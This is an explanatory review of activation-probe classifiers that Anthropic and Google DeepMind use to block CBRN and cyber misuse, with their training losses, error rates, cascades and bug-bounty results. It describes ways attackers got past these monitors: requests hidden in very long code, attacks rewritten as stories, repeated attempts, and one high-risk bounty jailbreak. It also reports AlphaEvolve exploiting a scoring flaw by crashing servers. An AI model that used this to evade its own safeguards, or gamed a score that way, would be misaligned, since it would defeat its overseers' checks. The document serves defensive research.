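Here y is the label of the whole exchange, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, which is −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the score. The weights a_t come from a softmax, so they add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how unequal they are. A τ close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring position, while a very large τ weights all positions almost equally. The researchers set τ to 1.

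In an invented example, a harmful exchange has four positions. Three are in the harmless opening, with z̄ = −3, and one is in the harmful part, with z̄ = 5. The probe has scored all four correctly. With equal weights, the loss would still be 2.29, almost all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. With softmax weights, the three opening positions together get 0.1% of the weight, so the loss is 0.01 and training hardly changes the scores.

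If the same four values occur in an exchange labelled harmless, the last one is a false alarm. Equal weights would give a loss of 1.29, while softmax weights give 5.00. The larger penalty suits live blocking, where one flag cuts off the rest of the answer. Weighting positions by the absolute value of z̄ would not work, because the confident harmless scores at the start would again get large weights.

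This loss does little to train the probe to flag a harmful exchange early, because the exchange adds almost nothing to the loss as long as some part of it scores high, even a part near the end. The tests also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even when harmful details might already have appeared. The researchers acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeeded.

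### The probe against text classifiers

The researchers first tested the probe, which used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful CBRN information. The training data contained no exchanges from these people. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

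With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. With fewer layers, the results were consistently worse. The probe did best with both changes to the training method and worst with neither. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best. The probe also did better with the softmax-weighted loss than with two losses from the 2025 system, both of which use the highest score reached so far. With those losses, only the highest-scoring token may affect training at a given moment, which can make it harder for the probe to learn.

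The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller text classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as many as the one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a strong result for a classifier that adds almost no computation. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many more. The WildChat threshold would not prevent these false positives, because a classifier can flag very few everyday conversations and still flag many questions from biologists and chemists.

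The researchers also combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their values:

z = α z_1 + (1 − α) z_2

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair needs more computation. To find out why, the researchers measured how similarly the classifiers in each pair ranked the same exchanges from least to most harmful. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did. The probe thus seems to make more independent errors, so it and the Haiku classifier are more likely to catch attacks that the other misses.

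This is some of the best evidence so far that activations can add something to a text classifier beyond saving computation. But both text classifiers were Anthropic language models trained on the same kind of data, so they probably make similar errors. A text classifier from another model family might also have complemented the Haiku classifier, but the comparison did not include one.

The reported results for the combinations are also too favourable, because the researchers chose the best α for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it. The effect is probably small, because they tuned only one number per pair, equal weights were already close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier, and the pair of text classifiers had the same advantage.

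### Two stages with a combined score

For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two values:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If a student's question about viruses gets a value of 2 from the probe and −5 from the text classifier, the combined value is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−5) = −1.15. This gives a score of 0.24, and the answer would probably continue. If the text classifier also gave 2, the score would be 0.88. The second stage would decide alone in a simpler cascade, but here the probe's value still has slightly more than half the weight, which makes use of the classifiers' different errors.

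Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the probe as building on the company's interpretability research. The probe is linear and runs on raw activations, without a sparse autoencoder.

The probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic. Since the probe itself uses almost no computation, the cascade's relative computation is about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is about an eightfold reduction, which matches the figure the researchers report. Combined with the earlier 5.4-fold reduction, it means the new system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

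On the recorded attacks, a cascade of this kind outperformed the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of that classifier's computation. Reducing computation that much would require passing on only about 1% of exchanges, so the production system uses a more cautious threshold. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the text classifier needs the same amount of computation whichever model it guards.

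The table compares the four systems. It gives computation relative to the rebuilt pair of 2025 classifiers, and vulnerabilities per thousand queries by attackers.

| System | Guarded model | Relative computation | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
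| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

### Refusals on real traffic

In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the text classifier, and the system would flag 500, less than 1% of those the classifier examined.

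Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison favors the new system, because the earlier figure was a statistically uncertain increase in a small sample. When Anthropic rebuilt the older pair of classifiers and measured it on production traffic, the refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%.

The refusal rate rose from 0.036% of queries with the cascade without probes to 0.050% with the new system. This may be partly because the probe tends to flag harmless science, although the two systems guarded different models and the traffic may also have differed. Some of the new system's robustness could come from a stricter threshold rather than from the probe, since a stricter threshold stops more attacks but also causes more refusals.

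The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that were flagged, although Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. It does not measure recall. The rate could also be much higher than this average among scientists, who are most likely to ask about pathogens and toxic chemicals for legitimate reasons.

### Attacks by paid testers

Anthropic tested the production system through its bug bounty programme, offering rewards of up to $35,000. This was the kind of adaptive test that its 2025 re-use study had called for. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack produced harmful answers to all eight questions.

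Anthropic therefore reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but this depends on a strict meaning of the term. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak at the start of their paper as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to meet that definition.

The new system has the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, but the counts are too small to show that it is more robust than the cascade without probes. If both were equally easy to break, attackers would find an average of about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even a system as weak as the older pair of classifiers would do this well about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the earlier rates as exact, which makes the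 evidence look stronger than it is.

The evidence for classifying whole exchanges is stronger. The three systems that do so had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. The probe's main demonstrated benefit is that the system needs much less compute, with no sign that it became easier to break.

Attackers took 30 hours to find the production system's only high-risk vulnerability. The researchers point out that this is longer than it took to find the first one in any other system. Because there was only one, 30 hours is also the production system's average, which is slightly below the cascade's average of 33. The attackers themselves reported the hours for individual vulnerabilities.

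Anthropic also changed the programme's rules for the tests of the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. These changes probably helped the attackers, so these later systems may be somewhat better than they appear from their results.

However, experts outside the programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes, so a good result in the bounty programme does not rule out success by more skilled attackers. The researchers also found that software bugs could let attackers through no matter how good the classifiers were, so they recommend testing the complete system.

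Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers of the model's output, because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than how it represents a request internally. The bounty results are compatible with this but do not test it directly, since the attackers faced the combined system. A direct test would compare attacks on the probe alone with attacks on a text classifier.

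### Which models the system guards

Anthropic has blocked CBRN content on some of its models since May 2025, but it is less clear when it began using the probe to do so. Cunningham and colleagues call the December 2025 test a shadow deployment, which blocks nothing. But in the same section they write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", and in an appendix they say the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment. Anthropic likewise refers to a month of deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

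These statements are consistent if the system ran in shadow mode in December and began blocking soon afterwards. The probe has therefore probably helped to block live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 since about the beginning of 2026. Neither publication gives a start date or names another model with the same system.

According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic uses classifiers based on the constitutional method to block output in real time from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The company says it has changed these classifiers repeatedly to make them more robust and less expensive, and that it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change. The system with the probe fits this description well, but Anthropic does not mention probes in its account of the classifiers, so readers cannot tell from the report whether all four models use one.

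Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological use. They are a standard safeguard on all its recent frontier models, according to the card. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap in this coverage for contractors that lasted until April 2026.

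Fable 5 also received a second, much broader set of biology classifiers. In Anthropic's apps, these hand a request to a less capable Claude Opus model rather than simply refusing it. At launch they covered almost all of biology, and a journalist at Understanding AI triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?" In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for these classifiers and retrained them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches as a result. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, and the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 again lists biology among the restricted domains.

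The August announcement describes the biology classifiers only as smaller AI systems that detect restricted requests and harmful answers. These could be text classifiers, probes or both. Anthropic has given more detail about its safeguards against cyber misuse. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Fable 5's cyber safeguards first screen the model's activations and then use a classifier for the final decision, as the CBRN system on Sonnet 4.5 does.

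## Google DeepMind's cyber misuse probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind also runs probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published tests of such probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported that their findings had informed the deployed probes. The probes take raw activations from one layer halfway through the model and classify only what the user writes. They do not use sparse autoencoders, on which Google DeepMind had earlier reported negative results.

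### Why cyber misuse is hard to classify

Requests for help with an attack closely resemble questions from people who defend computers, and somewhat resemble programming questions, which are far more common. Kramár and colleagues give "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an example of a harmful prompt. SQL injection means typing database commands into a web form so that the website runs them, and security staff also use it to test their own sites. The harmless examples include requests to review code for vulnerabilities and a question about how attackers exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software in the 2017 Equifax breach.

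Google's rules depend partly on facts outside the prompt. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini is allowed to analyse publicly known exploits and discuss defensive coding. It may also answer general questions about attack techniques, as long as they do not target a specific entity and the information is easy to find online. A classifier therefore has to estimate how much an answer would add to what a web search provides. A criminal and a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, could send the same prompt, and no classifier that works from the prompt alone could tell them apart, whether its input is text or activations.

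### Nine test sets and one weighted error

Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on four sets of harmless prompts and five sets of attacks:

| Test set | Contents | Error counted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding prompts, including user traffic with personal data removed | False alarms | 50 |
| Ordinary long prompts | Coding prompts padded with public code, over 900,000 tokens on average | False alarms | 50 |
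| Security questions | Harmless questions that resemble attacks, selected by experts | False alarms | 2 |
| Security conversations | Synthetic conversations about security that stay harmless | False alarms | 2 |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens, labelled by experts | Misses | 5 |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code | Misses | 5 |
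| Attack conversations | Synthetic conversations that start out harmless and turn malicious | Misses | 5 |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered with publicly available jailbreak methods | Misses | 5 |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories | Misses | 5 |

All nine sets differ from the training data because the researchers wanted to measure how well the probes work under distribution shift. They trained the main probes on about 3,200 examples, which included only 41 attack conversations and no long prompts or jailbreaks. The ordinary prompts used in testing also came from a different Google product than those used in training.

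To rank the classifiers on one scale, the researchers combined the nine error rates into a weighted error. Their published totals match this formula:

E = (50A + 2B + 5C) / 57

A is the average false positive rate on the two ordinary sets, B is the average on the two security sets, and C is the average share of attacks missed on the five attack sets. For the probe the researchers selected for further experiments, A was 0.97%, B was 9.1% and C was 16.5%. Their weighted average is (48.5 + 18.2 + 82.5) / 57, or about 2.6%.

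Because attacks are rare, one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts adds as much to the weighted error as ten extra points of missed attacks. Flagging a harmless security question adds little, because the researchers consider an occasional mistake there acceptable. A probe can therefore have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed about one in six on average.

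### Attention, MultiMax and rolling means

Because a plain average dilutes short harmful passages, Kramár and colleagues compared several designs that combine the tokens differently. In each of them, every activation h_j first passes through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units:

y_j = MLP(h_j)

The probe then computes its scores from the shorter vector y_j, which lets it pick up patterns that a weighted sum of the original entries would miss. For activations with 4,096 entries, this step takes roughly 0.8 million operations per token, far fewer than the billions that even a small language model uses.

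An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight:

f = Σ_k [ Σ_j exp(q_k · y_j) (v_k · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_k · y_j) ]

The index k identifies the probe's "heads", separate scorers whose results the probe adds up. For each head, the learned vector v_k determines how harmful a token looks, and q_k determines how much weight the token gets. If q_k were zero, the head would compute a plain average over all tokens.

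The probe can update this average as each token arrives, without going back over the earlier ones:

A_(n+1) = A_n + β_(n+1) (v_(n+1) − A_n)

A_n is a head's average after n tokens, v_(n+1) is the new token's value, and β_(n+1) is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

Learned weights delay the dilution but do not prevent it. In the earlier invented example, 20 harmful tokens have a value of 8 and all others have −2. If a single head gives each harmful token about 148 times as much weight as a harmless one, the weighted average is 7.9 in a prompt of 50 tokens, 0.3 in a document of 10,000 tokens and −1.97 in one of 900,000. After the sigmoid, the scores are above 0.99, 0.57 and 0.12, respectively.

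The MultiMax probe avoids averaging. Each head takes the highest value that any token reaches:

f = Σ_k max_j (v_k · y_j)

In the example, the result is 8 at every length. But a single harmless token with a high value is now enough to cause a false alarm, and longer prompts are more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in a million had such a value, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance.

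The third design, the maximum of rolling means, takes weighted averages over short windows and then uses the highest one. For a single head,

m_t = Σ_j α_j (v · y_j) / Σ_j α_j, with j running from t − 9 to t

f = max_t m_t

where α_j = exp(q · y_j) is the weight of token j. The default window is 10 tokens wide, and the probe has 10 heads. If all tokens in a window have equal weight, one stray token with a value of 8 among nine with −2 gives an average of −1, well below what a real attack would produce. The 20 harmful tokens of the example fill a whole window and still give 8, however long the prompt is.

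Anthropic's CBRN probe also averages over a short window (16 tokens in training), but it is linear and uses activations from every layer. The two studies appeared at about the same time, and Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe on all layers, so nobody has published a direct comparison of the two designs.

### What happens in very long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request in a large collection of code. The results of Kramár and colleagues on long prompts follow the pattern in the invented examples:

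| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
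| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The mean linear probe missed only 14% of short attacks, so it had learned to recognise them. It failed almost completely on long ones, mainly because of the averaging. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and did almost as badly as the mean linear probe on long ones.

Long prompts are also hard for some text classifiers. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models in the study, missed more than half of the long attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%. The selected probe missed fewer than any of the three models.

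The MultiMax probes detected nearly every long attack but raised many more false alarms. Their 7.8% false positive rate on ordinary long prompts alone added 3.4 percentage points to the weighted error. Averaging over 10 tokens before taking the maximum removed most of these false alarms but raised the share of missed attacks by less than three percentage points.

### Longer training data, random seeds and automated search

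Another remedy is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, but Kramár and colleagues report that training cost 22 times as much. The main obstacle is memory. At 4,096 two-byte entries per token, the activations of one 900,000-token prompt would fill about 7 gigabytes, so the engineers could not keep the whole dataset in the processors' memory and had to move it in and out during training.

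The 22-fold increase matters most to researchers who train thousands of probes, as this team did. It may be acceptable for a company that needs one good probe, since training a probe takes little computation compared with running Gemini. The rolling-mean design performed nearly as well without any long training examples, which also makes the probe easier to retrain when attackers change their methods.

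Probes with the same design and data can differ because training starts from random weights. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the probe with the lowest error on separate validation data. For the selected design, this lowered the weighted error only from 2.7% for the median seed to 2.6%. The choice of design had a much larger effect, since the mean linear probe had an error of 6.4% for its median seed.

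The attention probe is an exception. The best of its 100 seeds on the test data had an error of 1.8%, lower than any classifier in the main results, but the seed that the researchers chose had 3.5%. They probably missed the better seed because their validation data contained no long prompts, so they could not tell which seeds handled them well. The 1.8% is too favourable because it comes from choosing the seed on the test data. Even so, validating on a small number of long prompts might have achieved part of what the new designs did, with far fewer resources than training on long prompts.

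The researchers also automated the search for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers picked an early and a late program from the run, and both used maxima much like those of MultiMax. The late program also took the lowest value across the prompt and added gates, learned factors that scale each value up or down.

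The late program had a weighted error of 2.53%. When the researchers resampled their seeds to simulate repeating the whole procedure, the selected probe did better than this program 51% of the time, so AlphaEvolve's search performed about as well as the researchers' own designs. AlphaEvolve had an advantage, because its feedback included some long prompts, which the researchers otherwise kept for testing.

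Such a search can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. The team used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreak prompts, and it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. The team then changed the scoring to count missing responses as failures.

### Comparison with prompted language models

Kramár and colleagues used three prompted Gemini models as baselines. The table shows the weighted error and some of the individual error rates. The rows marked "probe" are classifiers that read activations, and the others are prompted language models.

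| Classifier | Weighted error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
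| Rolling-mean probe, tested with MultiMax | 2.50% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Selected rolling-mean probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |

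The selected probe came fairly close to Flash and Pro in performance and clearly outperformed Flash Lite. The researchers estimated that it needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It flagged half as many harmless security questions as Flash and missed far fewer known jailbreaks. But it flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, more than twice Flash's rate. On a million such prompts, that would mean 7,000 false alarms, compared with about 3,000 for Flash.

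Kramár and colleagues also write that the rolling-mean probe tested with MultiMax "outperforms all LLMs". Their results contradict this, since the probe's error of 2.50% is higher than both Flash's and Pro's. The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft, which weighted missed attacks at 1 instead of 5. With that weighting, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The rolling-mean probe tested with MultiMax had an error of 0.95%, still slightly higher than Pro's.

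The ranking of probes and language models thus depends on how much a missed attack counts. When missed attacks had the lower weight, the researchers could set stricter thresholds for the probes, and the selected probe then missed 70% of rewritten attacks. The prompted models gave a verdict with no threshold to adjust, so their error rates stayed the same under both sets of weights. The comparison would have been fairer if these models had given adjustable scores, as McKenzie and colleagues' prompted models did.

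The language models also had no training for the task. The researchers tried eight other prompts, but none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks, so better wording alone would probably not have changed the results much. The study shows that a trained probe can perform nearly as well as a much larger model not trained for the task. It does not show whether activations are a better input than text, because the researchers did not fine-tune a text classifier on the examples they used for the probes.

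The mean linear probe's weak result may partly reflect how it was trained. On public datasets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, the team's linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. Kramár and colleagues explain that they had tuned their training settings for larger probes. A well-trained linear probe would therefore probably do better than 6.18%, although averaging would still dilute short attacks in long prompts. The plain attention probe did as well as any other design on the public datasets, where prompt length did not change in this way between training and testing. Rolling means therefore seem to have an advantage only when prompts are much longer than those in training.

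### A cascade that trusts extreme scores

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a prompted language model. Their cascade has two thresholds, τ_1 and τ_2, and three possible outcomes for a probe score s:

- s ≤ τ_1: treat the prompt as harmless
- τ_1 < s < τ_2: let the language model decide
- s ≥ τ_2: treat the prompt as an attack

Anthropic's CBRN system, by contrast, sends every exchange with a high probe score to a text classifier before blocking anything. Google's design skips the language model call for prompts with very high scores. This also preserves the probe's correct decisions on attacks that the language model would miss, such as many of the known jailbreaks. However, if the probe gives a harmless prompt a very high score, the language model cannot correct the mistake. When attacks are very rare, even a small number of these mistakes could outnumber the genuine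 attacks above τ_2.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start from a system that sends every prompt to the language model and calculate what happens if the probe takes over some of the decisions. They sort the prompts by probe score. If the probe labels the k lowest-scoring prompts harmless, the weighted error changes by

L(k) = Σ_i (ℓ_i(harmless) − ℓ_i(model)), with i running from 1 to k

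where ℓ_i(harmless) is what prompt i adds to the error if the system treats it as harmless, and ℓ_i(model) is what it adds if the language model decides. A similar sum, R(m), gives the change if the probe labels the m highest-scoring prompts as attacks. The two choices do not affect each other, so the total change is L(k) + R(m), and the cascade saves k + m calls. The procedure moves whichever threshold adds less error per call saved. Some steps even lower the error, because the probe is right about prompts on which the language model is wrong.

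The cascade had its lowest error when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and that error was lower than either classifier's alone. Sending a random 8% would give an expected error of about 2.59% (0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%), barely better than the probe's 2.64%, so the probe's mistakes must be concentrated among its uncertain scores. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every level of computation, even though the researchers left out Pro's reasoning tokens when estimating its computation.

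Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Flash can beat Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. But a cascade that sends 8% of prompts to Flash should need about a twelfth, if those prompts are of average length. The reported figure may refer to a cascade that sends about 2%, which would already be slightly better than Flash alone but would not yet reach the lowest error. The prompts sent to Flash might also be shorter than average.

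The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weaker. The researchers drew their curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best point look somewhat better than it is. They also warn readers to be careful about the apparent order of the methods, because the confidence intervals of most points overlap.

Even these intervals leave out part of the uncertainty. The probes' intervals show how much the result might vary with another 100 seeds, but not with other test prompts. The intervals for the language models cover only the limited number of test prompts. Some test sets are small. The percentages for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contained just 61 conversations.

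A few prompts can therefore shift the ranking. Of the 812 ordinary long prompts in the test data, the selected probe flagged ten (1.23%) and Flash flagged six (0.74%). Because false alarms on ordinary prompts are weighted so heavily, this difference of four prompts accounts for more than a third of the gap in weighted error between the two classifiers. The large differences, such as the failure of averaging on long prompts, are much more reliable.

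### Rewritten and repeated attacks

The selected probe did worst on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. A rewritten request might no longer be harmful, so Kramár and colleagues also checked the target model's answers. An automated grader compared each one with a reference answer, which a version of Gemini without safety training had given to the original request. A rewritten attack counted as successful only if the classifier missed it and the target model's answer was at least as harmful as the reference answer.

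The ranking reversed on known jailbreaks, where the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Many known methods add unusual strings or fixed phrases around an unchanged request, so the harmful tokens may still fill a window of ten tokens. A story can spread the same request over several paragraphs so that no single passage looks dangerous. This would explain why a probe with short windows does badly on stories, but the researchers did not test it. The plain attention probe, which covers the whole prompt at once, missed 43% of the stories, so the short window is unlikely to be the only cause.

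Both types of classifier also had trouble with conversations that turned malicious gradually. The selected probe missed 26% of these and Flash missed 14%. The probe's training data contained only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help.

The researchers called the rewritten set "adaptive", but each attack in it is a single attempt that did not use feedback from the classifier. They had first built a more elaborate attacker, a language model that got ten turns per request and learned after each turn whether it had evaded the classifier and obtained a harmful answer. They then compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If M of N first attempts succeed on a request, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

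P = 1 − (1 − M/N)^T

At a success rate of 4 in 20, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 89% of the time. Across 100 requests, simply repeating attempts worked better than using the attacker that learned from feedback. This is probably due more to the attacker than to the classifiers, since a person who understood the feedback could use it to find a method that works repeatedly. Anthropic's CBRN system faced a much harder test from paid testers, who spent weeks on it.

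The formula also shows that a classifier provides little protection when an attacker can keep trying. After AlphaEvolve improved the instructions for rewriting, single attempts succeeded 26% of the time. If every request were equally vulnerable, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with a probability of 95%. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others. The researchers write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

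The study does not cover attacks that can be recognised only from the model's answer, such as those that led Anthropic to develop its exchange classifier. Kramár and colleagues describe probes on the model's output as an important next step.

### What Google has disclosed about live use

Kramár and colleagues state that Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and they thank an internal team called Gemini Introspection for adding them. They do not name the models or products or give a start date. It is unclear whether the live system uses the selected probe, another design or a cascade.

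The researchers also do not say what the live system does after a flag. When describing their method, they say a high score can trigger a "misuse mitigation" in place of the normal answer, which could be a refusal or a more cautious reply, but they do not confirm that the live system works this way. They publish no flag rate or error rates from live traffic. The 0.7% false positive rate is a poor estimate of the live rate, because Google may use a different threshold and the ordinary test prompts were all about coding.

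Google's later publications describe the cyber safeguards only in general terms. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google tests whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the early warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The model solved 11 of 12 hard security challenges but none of 13 new ones that simulated complete attacks. The company kept safeguards in place as a precaution and said they may include "query filters" and the filtering of inputs. A probe would fit either description, but the report does not mention one.

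Four Google DeepMind model cards from 2026 do not mention probes. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published a month after the study of probes, notes that cyber safeguards remain in use and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), from May, refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, mentions stronger safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse to make the model harder to jailbreak. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, lists "updated safeguards" in the same two areas and reports that the model reached the early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The cards therefore do not show whether the changes in July and August involved probes.

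Google seems to respond to misuse in more than one way. Its update on responsible AI (2026) describes continuous monitoring after launch by automated systems and human reviewers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) distinguishes safeguards that act while the model is answering from later monitoring and action against accounts. A probe could be used either during the answer or in later monitoring.

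The choice between them affects how much protection the probe gives. An attacker can keep rewriting a request until a version gets through if a flag only stops one answer, but is likely to attract attention soon if flags count against the account. If each attempt has a 42% chance of evading the probe and attempts are independent, only about 1% of attackers would make five attempts without a flag. But at a false positive rate of 0.7%, a programmer who sent 100 harmless prompts would have a 50% chance of at least one flag. To act against accounts fairly, Google would need to set a stricter threshold, require several flags or add a second check.

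## Anthropic's cyber misuse probes since Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic announced probes against cyber misuse in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. It has since explained in some detail which security work it blocks and who can get an exemption, but it has published very little about the probes themselves.

### The February announcement

Anthropic's tests of hacking skill had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles, when it had 30 attempts at each. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* that it had also found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, had no formal threshold for cyber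 risk, so it did not require the new safeguards that Anthropic added.

The system card mentions the probes in one sentence, which says that the safeguards "include efficient probes for faster detection". Anthropic adds that it may intervene in real time and block traffic it detects as malicious. The passage does not describe the probes' design, training data or error rates. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic had developed six cybersecurity probes, which measured activations while the model generated its response. Google's probes classify only what the user writes. A probe that runs during the answer could catch a harmless-looking request that leads to a working exploit, but neither account reports a test of this.

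Anthropic expected the safeguards to obstruct some honest users. The system card says that blocking "may create friction" for legitimate research. The company's blog post, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), says, "This will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work."

Blocking began soon afterward. On April 6, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could not resume sessions in which they had been developing exploits.

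### From monitoring to blocking

Anthropic's next model with strong hacking skills, Claude Mythos Preview, was available only to vetted partners, who used it to secure their own systems and widely used open-source software. According to the model's system card, probes monitored the partners' exchanges but did not block any, so that defenders could work freely. Anthropic planned to start blocking exchanges in models for general release.

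According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic wanted to test the safeguards on Opus 4.7, a less capable model, before releasing Mythos-class models more widely. The safeguards blocked prohibited and high-risk requests, and security professionals could apply for an exemption through a new Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Claude Opus 4.8.

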